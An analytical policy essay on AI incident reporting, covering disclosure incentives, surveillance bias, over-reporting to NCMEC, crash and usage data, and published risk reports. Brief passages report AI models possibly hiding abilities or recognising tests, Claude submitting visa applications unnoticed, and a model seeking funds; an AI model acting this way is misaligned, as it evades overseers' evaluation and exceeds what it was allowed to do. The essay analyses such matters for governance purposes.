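The register is empty both when developers have no duty and when they have only a duty to disclose. But with no duty, developers fix 20 faults that reach the public under a duty to disclose alone.

Under the duty, a developer that tests is 0.2 worse off than one that doesn't, so the expected penalty for not testing only has to exceed 0.2 to make testing the better choice. If inspectors inspect one developer in ten, the fine must exceed 2. Inspectors would only have to check whether the developer had run the test, which is easier than finding the faults.

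A legal duty to test would work in the same way, but it would encourage superficial tests. Suppose a test that costs 0.1 and finds a fault only 1% of the time would satisfy the law. It would leave the developer 0.06 worse off, against 0.2 for the proper test, so the developer would choose it. Regulators therefore have to specify which tests count. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. A fixed test for AI would probably leave more gaps than these rules do for familiar products, because new models can do things that the test's designers did not anticipate.

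Making tests cheaper won't always get firms to test. In the example above, if disclosure cost 12 instead of 6, the developer would prefer not to know about the fault even if the test were free. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) studied firms that can test for free in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*.

Less testing is not always a loss, either. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may hide bad results have too much incentive to investigate, and that a duty to disclose corrects this. But a later paper, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, shows that the duty no longer gives the ideal outcome if sellers know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers usually know more about their models than their customers do, so Shavell's result is not very reassuring here.

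California exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, so developers can look for this behaviour without creating a reportable incident. GovAI recommends extending the law to near misses and to incidents during testing. This would make the record more complete but would also give developers more reason not to look. The extension should therefore come with a duty to monitor, such as the one in OpenAI's proposed amendment.

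A duty to report can also change what outsiders infer from silence. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that risk lawsuits if they hide bad news. In their model, the threat of litigation made companies publish less good news, though Marinovic and Varas still think stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors. If AI developers had to report every serious incident, people might reasonably treat an empty record as good news, but they would be right only if the developer had looked for incidents.

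### Hospitals that look harder look worse

Surveillance bias occurs when an organisation seems to have more problems because it searches for them more thoroughly. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined this bias in 2,786 American hospitals. This quality measure is the rate of blood clots after surgery, which was part of hospitals' public ratings. The study used Medicare claims from 954,926 surgical stays to sort the hospitals into four equal groups by how often each hospital scanned patients for clots.

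| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots recorded per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots per 100 scans (calculated from the rows above) | 15.6 | 8.1 |

Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave patients the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often. Yet they recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8 at the hospitals with the fewest such signs. A patient who used the ratings to choose a hospital could easily have picked a worse one.

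Hospitals might also scan more because their patients are sicker. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk, but a follow-up study, *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014), reports that critics questioned the adjustment because it relied on administrative data. The last row of the table is some evidence against sicker patients being the explanation. If the hospitals that scanned most just had more patients with obvious symptoms, their scans should have found clots about as often as other hospitals' scans. They found clots only about half as often, which suggests that these hospitals also scanned patients with milder signs.

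A hospital could improve its rating by ordering fewer scans. Ric Day, a clinical pharmacologist, told MJA InSight (2013) that such measures could create a "perverse incentive" to game the system.

Ranking AI developers by incident counts would create the same incentive. Anthropic, which found four break-ins by searching its own records, would rank below a developer that had never searched.

Dividing incidents by the number of searches would not solve this. In the table, it reverses the ranking and makes the hospitals that scanned most look safest. An organisation that rarely searches will probably start where trouble is most obvious, so a high share of its searches will find something. For a fair comparison, regulators would need to choose similar samples of each developer's records and have them all searched the same way. Otherwise, a published count is hard to interpret unless the developer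 also discloses how many records it searched, how it chose them and what it was looking for.

### When firms report too much

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and regulators can fine them for missing one. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed how large fines can make these reports less useful. Suppose filing a report costs a bank $50, and the fine for failing to report a criminal transaction is $1 million. The bank will then report any transaction with more than a 1-in-20,000 chance of being criminal. The authorities receive the reports they need but can't pick them out from the rest. Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report, which would give banks a reason to filter out the least suspicious transactions.

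Something similar happened with AI and child abuse material. Federal law requires American companies to report such material when they become aware of it on their services, but does not require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to police. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

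Amazon accounts for most of that jump. It was scanning billions of files from the public web before using them to train its models, and it reported every possible match. A spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that the company had set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Amazon says its staff later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports and confirmed only 4,376. It retracted the rest.

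Even the confirmed images were not evidence of AI-generated abuse. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to a single "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form. Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, for real images in training data and for users' text requests. In July 2025 the New York Times wrote of 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article. According to Pfefferkorn, none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, but this did not become public for six months.

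The correction then went too far the other way when Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated material were very rare. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, making or trying to make it. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received roughly 400,000 AI-linked reports in 2025, about six times the total for 2024. NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played in more than 133,000 of them, though EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives the number of these unclear cases as more than 200,000.

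The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has a count that doesn't depend on companies' reports. It identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The problem therefore seems to be growing, though this count too depends on how hard the charity looks.

### What investigators could use

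Amazon's reports contained no information investigators could act on. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they did not even include the file or its hash, a digital fingerprint that would have identified it. A form with more fields would help, but NCMEC pointed out that any form's usefulness is limited by the information companies choose to enter.

Other companies also left out essential facts. In 2025 more than 10% of the industry's reports lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened, so NCMEC could not send them to the right police force. The location matters because 77% of the reports concerned users outside the United States. Two chatbot developers, Character Technologies and xAI, were among the companies that left it out of more than half of their reports. By early 2026 NCMEC was seeing significant improvements from Amazon and xAI. Amazon says it has since greatly reduced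 its rate of false alarms.

Companies can report too much material and still leave out important details. According to The Washington Times (2026), the messaging service Discord reported images of adults and of animal abuse as child exploitation, and often omitted locations and account details. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, but the companies that submitted them had labelled only about 11,000. Meta told Senator Chuck Grassley that even complete reports can exceed what police in many countries can handle.

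In 2024 Congress also required companies to report suspected child sex trafficking. Such reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call*. NCMEC attributes the rise to the new law and says the crime itself is not new. This is some evidence that a duty to report doesn't always discourage companies from looking. But the count can't show whether companies searched harder or only reported cases they would have found anyway. Just over 300 of the more than 2,000 registered companies filed any report in 2025, and five of them filed over three-quarters of the total.

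A flood of this kind is unlikely under California's AI law, because few events qualify. It is more likely under the EU's Article 73, which will cover far more events and companies. Regulators could reduce the risk by making the most important fields compulsory and by requiring a person to review automated reports before a company files them.

### Logs and whistleblowers

Good logs make it easier to look for harms. If they reduced the cost of the test in the model from 1 to 0.7, the developer would run it even with a duty to disclose, because the expected gain is 0.8. Logs also let an inspector check later what a developer could have known. Hoefer reports that the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence and reconstruct what their agents did. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic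 logs for at least six months. However, somebody still has to read the logs, and storing private conversations for longer creates a privacy risk.

Whistleblowers can help when people inside a company know about a harm that managers don't report. They can't report an incident that nobody has noticed, but they can reveal that managers cancelled a test or told staff not to investigate. In the model, this raises the expected penalty for not testing, if the law has one. California's ban on materially false statements could already apply if a large developer cancelled a test it had promised in its published safety framework.

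SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards. An engineer who discovers an incident while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report suspected violations of law, so it would be less useful if the incident was dangerous but legal.

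### Safe harbours and victims' claims

A candid incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer notes, these details help other developers prevent the next incident, but they could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove a case against the company. Safe harbours are meant to remove this reason for silence. If a safe harbour reduced the cost of disclosure in the model from 6 to 4, the expected gain from testing would rise to 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2, and the developer would test.

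The main objection is that safe harbours can protect companies at the expense of the people they have harmed. Victims' claims also give companies a reason to look for faults. Suppose that claims make up 4 of the 10 that the developer saves by fixing a fault. If a law abolished those claims whether or not the developer looked, fixing the fault would save only 6. Even with the lower cost of disclosure, the expected gain from testing would be 0.2 × (6 − 4) = 0.4, and the developer would stop testing. Polinsky and Shavell's model supports the same point, because a duty to disclose doesn't discourage testing in the model when companies must compensate everyone their products harm and customers therefore don't need to worry about the risk.

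A law could instead abolish claims only for faults that the developer had found and reported. Developers would still have a reason to look for faults, but people already injured by a reported fault would lose their compensation, and developers would have less reason to prevent faults.

Narrower protection seems better to us. The law could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself in court but leave them free to use the logs, emails and witnesses behind it. American law already does something like this for hospitals. Under a 2005 act, the safety reports they send to specialised organisations are generally confidential and inadmissible, but this protection doesn't cover patients' medical records. An AI law would also have to require developers to notify the people they had harmed, since a right to sue is little use to somebody who doesn't know that an AI model was involved.

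### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The disaster led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976.

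Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA confidential reports of hazards and mistakes. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them. If somebody reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not stop victims from suing.

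Several features of this system would suit AI. Individuals can report without their employer's permission, the organisation that receives the reports can't punish anyone, and everyone in the industry can read the lessons. Airlines must also report accidents to a separate investigator, so the confidential system adds to mandatory reporting instead of replacing it.

Other features of aviation reporting would be harder to copy. Pilots have a stronger personal reason to report hazards than most software engineers do, because a hazard they ignore may kill them. Aviation also has many airlines and hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing names usually hides who was involved. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed account of an unusual failure might identify the company, but a vaguer one would teach its rivals less.

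Such a system also wouldn't produce a reliable count. NASA warns that its reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to file them.

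## What do usage figures add to incident counts?

Even a complete record of incidents would not show which products are safest, because some products get far more use than others. Analysts therefore divide the number of harms by exposure, meaning the amount of use, which they can measure in hours, users or miles. Here is an invented example:

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 10 |
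| Hours of use | 20 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 2 | 5 |

Product Y has a quarter as many reports as the other product, but two and a half times as many per hour of use. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If both products had the same underlying rate per hour, Y would have ten or more of the 50 reported incidents only about 1.3% of the time.

A regulator who wants to know where most people are getting hurt should still use the count and look at X first. A school choosing between the products needs the rate.

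Usage figures can't correct for incidents that never reach the record. If E is exposure, dividing both sides of the formula from the first section by E gives

R/E = (H/E) × c × d × j × f

The reported rate equals the true rate, H/E, only if every harm involves a covered firm that detects it, judges it reportable and files a report. Automated driving, where companies have had to report incidents for years, shows how much exposure and detection matter.

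### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has ordered named companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without human involvement, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. For both, companies must report any crash that happened within 30 seconds of the system being in use if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. For automated driving systems, they must also report many minor crashes.

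NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025:

- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one.
- They no longer report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle had to be towed away.
- They no longer report a minor crash in which another vehicle hit an automated one and caused damage of $1,000 or less.
- Usually only one company reports each crash, where previously several might have.
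- Companies with nothing to report no longer have to confirm this every month.

These changes make it hard to compare counts from before and after June 2025, because the number of reports could fall without any improvement in safety. Removing duplicates makes the record more accurate. But without the monthly confirmations, a company that had no crashes looks the same as one that forgot to report.

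The order has never required companies to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, and in May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can request mileage when it investigates a company. This is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, since one strange crash can reveal a fault however many miles the fleet has driven. But the public may be tempted to compare the counts, which can't be compared fairly without usage figures.

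Comparing incident counts between places requires usage figures, just as comparing products does. Companies have reported 1,352 automated-vehicle crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). These counts don't show that California's roads are almost six times as dangerous as Texas's, because the vehicles may drive more in California. The *Overview* infers from the counts that the vehicles operate mainly in those three states. That is probably right, but a safety comparison needs usage figures that aren't themselves estimated from crashes.

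### Why Tesla files most of the reports

After two fatal crashes involving Ford cars, the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, examined the driver-assistance reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each.

Detection seems to explain much of this, though mileage might explain some of it. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, the data that cars send back to their manufacturer. Going by the NTSB's figures, other carmakers learned of only about a quarter of theirs that way. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The company found out about one of the two fatal crashes nearly two weeks later, from an online forum post, and about the other after a month, when investigators called.

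Mileage figures alone would not make these companies comparable. A carmaker that detected a larger share of its crashes would still look more dangerous than one that detected a smaller share, just as the hospitals that scanned most for blood clots looked worse than those that scanned less.

The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, and recommended that new cars with driver assistance automatically notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash. In 2017 it had recommended that manufacturers report the miles driven with these systems switched on, but NHTSA never required this. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes a broader rule that would require companies technically able to monitor their cars to identify and report crashes. The same rule would suit AI developers, who can usually search their own logs.

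Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports objects mainly to the loss of the descriptions, since a crash on a public road is rarely a trade secret. The other two fields matter for calculating rates. If a company updates its software in March, comparing the two versions fairly requires the crashes and miles for each, and outsiders can't match crashes to miles without knowing which version the car was running.

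### California's miles and takeovers

From early on until April 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report each year how far they had driven and how often a "disengagement" occurred. A disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that safety required the human driver to take over. Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

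Dividing takeovers by miles gave a rate, which journalists used to rank companies. But companies had "a lot of leeway" in how they reported, according to Techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*. Apple, for example, had been counting almost every takeover, tens of thousands in all. In July 2018 it began counting only "important" ones, which might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles. Its rate improved enormously because the definition changed, though Apple explained the change openly and the narrower count may have been more informative.

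A company could also improve its rate by driving more on easier roads. If a car needs ten takeovers in 10,000 miles of city driving, another 10,000 miles on an empty motorway with no takeovers will halve the rate, even though the car drives no better in the city.

California abolished the takeover reports in April 2026. Companies now report total miles, certain system failures, and immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Officials previously learned of stuck cars only from social media and the news. The new requirements also cover commercial services, which did not have to file takeover reports. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies testing vehicles report mileage monthly and commercial operators report it quarterly. The first quarterly reports are due by the end of September 2026.

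Companies must also report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies have much less room for judgement in applying this test than in deciding whether a takeover was necessary for safety. AI laws could use similar tests for some incidents, such as whether an agent sent data to an address outside its test environment.

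### How many chatbot users are in crisis?

The American frontier AI laws do not require developers to report how much people use their models, but some developers publish figures voluntarily. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of three problems. The last column applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman announced the same month.

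| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

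These are estimates of exposure to a dangerous situation, not of harm. They don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse, what happened to these users afterwards, or where they live. People in crisis also use telephones and search engines, so the fact that many of them use ChatGPT is not evidence that ChatGPT caused their crises.

Rare events are difficult to measure, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are suicidal, and a detector finds 800 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or 999 people. It would report 1,799 suicidal users, more than half of them wrongly. A small change to the detector could therefore make the problem seem to grow or shrink. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

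OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut undesirable responses in conversations about suicide by 65%. But it did not publish how common those responses had been, so outsiders can't calculate how many remained. In a separate test, the new model responded as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm. Applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would be wrong, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong.

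### California's reports on companion chatbots

California will soon require some figures of this kind from operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Under California Legislature's *CA SB243*, operators with users in the state must report every year from July 2027 to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. Operators must describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts and state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

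The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A high number could mean that an operator has many users, that many of them are in distress, or that its chatbot is good at recognising distress. A chatbot that never noticed a suicidal user would produce a count of zero. The law does not require operators to report how many users they have, so readers won't be able to calculate referrals per user.

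An earlier version of the bill would have been more informative. It provided for regular independent audits. It would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The second figure would have come closer to measuring dangerous behaviour than a count of referrals, because a referral normally means a safeguard worked.

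The Office of Suicide Prevention could make the reports more useful by inviting operators to add their number of users and hours of use. Knowing which referrals went to people in California would also let officials compare them with calls to crisis lines there.

### Use by country and purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic have published broader studies of how people use their chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, reports that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while relationships and personal reflection made up about 2% of messages.

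Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index analysed a sample of Claude conversations by country. The United States accounted for about 22% of use and India for about 7%. Singapore used Claude more than four times as much as expected for the size of its working-age population. Programming made up more than half of use in India, compared with roughly a third worldwide.

Purpose matters because an hour of programming and an hour of medical advice carry different risks. The invented products from the start of this section could have divided their hours like this:

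| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Homework help | 19 incidents in 19 million hours (1 per million) | 1 incident in 1 million hours (1 per million) |
| Medical advice | 21 incidents in 1 million hours (21 per million) | 9 incidents in 1 million hours (9 per million) |
| All use | 2 per million | 5 per million |

Y is as safe as X for homework and less than half as dangerous for medical advice. Its overall incident rate is higher only because half of its use is medical. If usage figures gave only total hours, the safer product would look more dangerous.

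The voluntary studies can't yet support such calculations. Anthropic published each country's share of use but not the total number of conversations, so nobody outside the company can work out how many took place in India. Each company also chose its own categories and publication dates.

For AI agents, the number of completed tasks would measure exposure better than the number of users, because one user can leave dozens of agents working overnight. For an agent that pays bills, the number of payments would be better still.

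### When firms count their own users

The EU's Digital Services Act ties legal duties to usage figures. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Those with 45 million or more face heavier duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Companies count their own users, and a low count lets them avoid the heavier duties.

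Some user counts have led to disputes. The fashion retailer Zalando reported 83 million users but argued that only about 31 million should count, because most of its sales were of its own goods rather than those of other sellers on its platform. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which customers had seen the other sellers' products. The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million users in February 2024. That August it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million, and the European Commission looked into whether its count was accurate. As with the thresholds discussed earlier, a figure just below the 45 million line does not prove manipulation.

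Such figures can change quickly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 41 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. Six months later the figure was about 120 million. In the period to March 2026, ChatGPT had 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Rapid growth explains these numbers better than manipulation does, because a company trying to stay below the threshold would be unlikely to report figures so far above it.

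The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The decision rests on the company's own user figures, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). As of early December 2026, the heavier duties that come with the designation do not yet apply. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027. After that, OpenAI will have to publish average monthly users for each EU country. Those figures could serve as a rough measure of exposure, though they won't distinguish someone who asks one question a month from someone who talks to ChatGPT every night.

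Incident rates would give companies the opposite incentive, to overstate their user numbers, because more users make the rate lower. A company with 50 million users and 100 incidents has a rate of 2 per million. If it claimed only 44 million users to escape the heavier duties, its rate would rise to about 2.3. Regulators could use the same audited user figure to set duties and calculate incident rates, so that a company that understated its users would report a higher rate and one that overstated them would risk heavier duties.

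### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, so detailed usage records could do serious damage if they leaked. But a regulator can calculate incident rates without seeing any conversations. It needs only totals, such as hours of use by country, broad purpose and product version. It could also withhold figures for very small groups, because a report that three people in a small town discussed suicide last week might identify them.

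Driving regulators already make such compromises. NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but not the day, and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. In California, makers of privately owned automated cars must report every immobilisation but may leave out when and where it happened. Officials can count the events without following anyone's movements.

Producing the totals can intrude on privacy, because a person or an automated system has to classify the conversations. Automated systems can do this without showing the text to staff, and OpenAI must already be classifying conversations to produce its estimates. Regulators should require companies to disclose how accurate the classification is, because when an event is rare, misclassified conversations can easily outnumber real cases.

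Companies have a stronger case for keeping detailed commercial figures secret than for withholding their total number of users. They often announce that total themselves, and EU law already requires many of them to publish it. Hours of use by country and purpose, for example, could show a rival where a company is growing. A regulator could receive the exact figures and publish them six months later, in broad bands, or only as incident rates.

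Combined with incident counts, usage totals could show whether harm per hour of use is rising and whether medical advice is riskier than homework help. To determine whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death, an investigator would need the conversation itself, which would require much tighter rules than totals do on who may read it.

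## Do published risk reports tell outsiders anything?

Risk reports are supposed to describe what could still go wrong, while incident counts and usage figures describe what has already happened. The published versions show what a developer has promised, which problems it admits to and what it has changed since the last version. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous its models are, because outsiders can't repeat most of the tests behind them.

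### What developers publish

A safety framework under SB 53 describes how a large frontier developer will assess and handle catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies each new model and, according to CalMatters, must cover the model's intended uses, restrictions on using it, how the company deals with catastrophic risk, and whether an independent third party reviewed that work. Developers often put this information in a system card, a long account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Several companies published system cards before any law required them to.

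Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without giving it away, and keep the full text for five years. The EU's code of practice gives the public less. Companies that sign it send their full framework and model reports to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

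According to *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or named a capability level at which it would pause development.

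The test measured good practice. A framework could score 20% and still comply with SB 53, which mostly requires a company to describe its approach rather than adopt a particular one.

### One risk report, item by item

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the more detailed documents of this kind. It covers Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model, and an unreleased one called Model 2. The main section makes a series of numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they hide during tests. It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

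Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describe several of the report's findings. The table shows how far an outsider could verify them.

| Item in the report | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations is "low" | The previous rating was "very low" | The internal tests and monitoring behind the rating |
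| Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2 | Whether it later releases the model | What the model can do and how staff use it |
| Claude speeds up Anthropic's research, but not yet twofold | Nothing | The estimate |
| No model meets the threshold for novel weapons | How the threshold's wording has changed | The judgement that the models fall short of it |
| Biology safeguards were missing from contractors' chats for eleven months | That Anthropic admits it | The number of chats, and whether anyone misused them |
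| A redacted incident | That there was one | What happened and how serious it was |

The changes are more informative than the ratings. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, which is an admission against its own interest. It also changed its weapons threshold, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give such people significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Someone who read only the verdict would not know that the threshold had been raised.

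Outsiders can run some tests themselves. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Approved organisations can apply to use Mythos itself. But outsiders cannot repeat tests on a model that Anthropic keeps internal, or check how well the company monitors its staff's use of it.

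An independent reviewer with access to the unredacted text can close part of this gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. In another report under the same policy, Anthropic says it redacts text that could help people misuse its models, as well as commercially sensitive text when the public benefit of releasing it is too small to justify doing so. It asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

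The August report has had less outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review but has not done so, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may catch errors but isn't independent of the company. Outsiders also can't check Claude's assessment of an incident they can't read about.

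The August report also leaves out what Anthropic had not yet discovered. It covers events up to 15 July. Claude had submitted the first of its visa applications by then, but the company found out only in September. Later disclosures can leave gaps too. In its follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and what period its search of old test runs covered, or how close one model had come to getting the funds it sought.

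### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they made public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, which Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant decline. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

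Part of the fall in the average may reflect changes to the index. The 2025 edition added questions about training data, usage and monitoring, and it scored several companies, including xAI, for the first time.

The companies' choices seem to explain much of the variation in transparency scores. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, and earned about five times as many points for information about how they built their models. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on incentives across the industry.

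The index appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline but can't show what the law has changed. It also measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company could earn a point for describing a risk assessment that missed the most serious risk. Bommasani told CalMatters that the law's effect will depend heavily on how officials enforce it and what resources they have.

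### When a company may have broken its own framework

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The first public test came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such models, and The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put them in place.

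OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026) reports that the company was confident it had complied. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model.

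The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. No enforcement action over the allegation has become public since. Outsiders can't tell from this whether officials never opened an investigation, cleared OpenAI or are still working on the case.

The dispute does show one benefit of publication, since The Midas Project could make its allegation only by comparing the framework with OpenAI's own account of the model. Outsiders have checked Anthropic in the same way. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* compares Anthropic's policy with dates in its documents and argues that the company published its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview too late.

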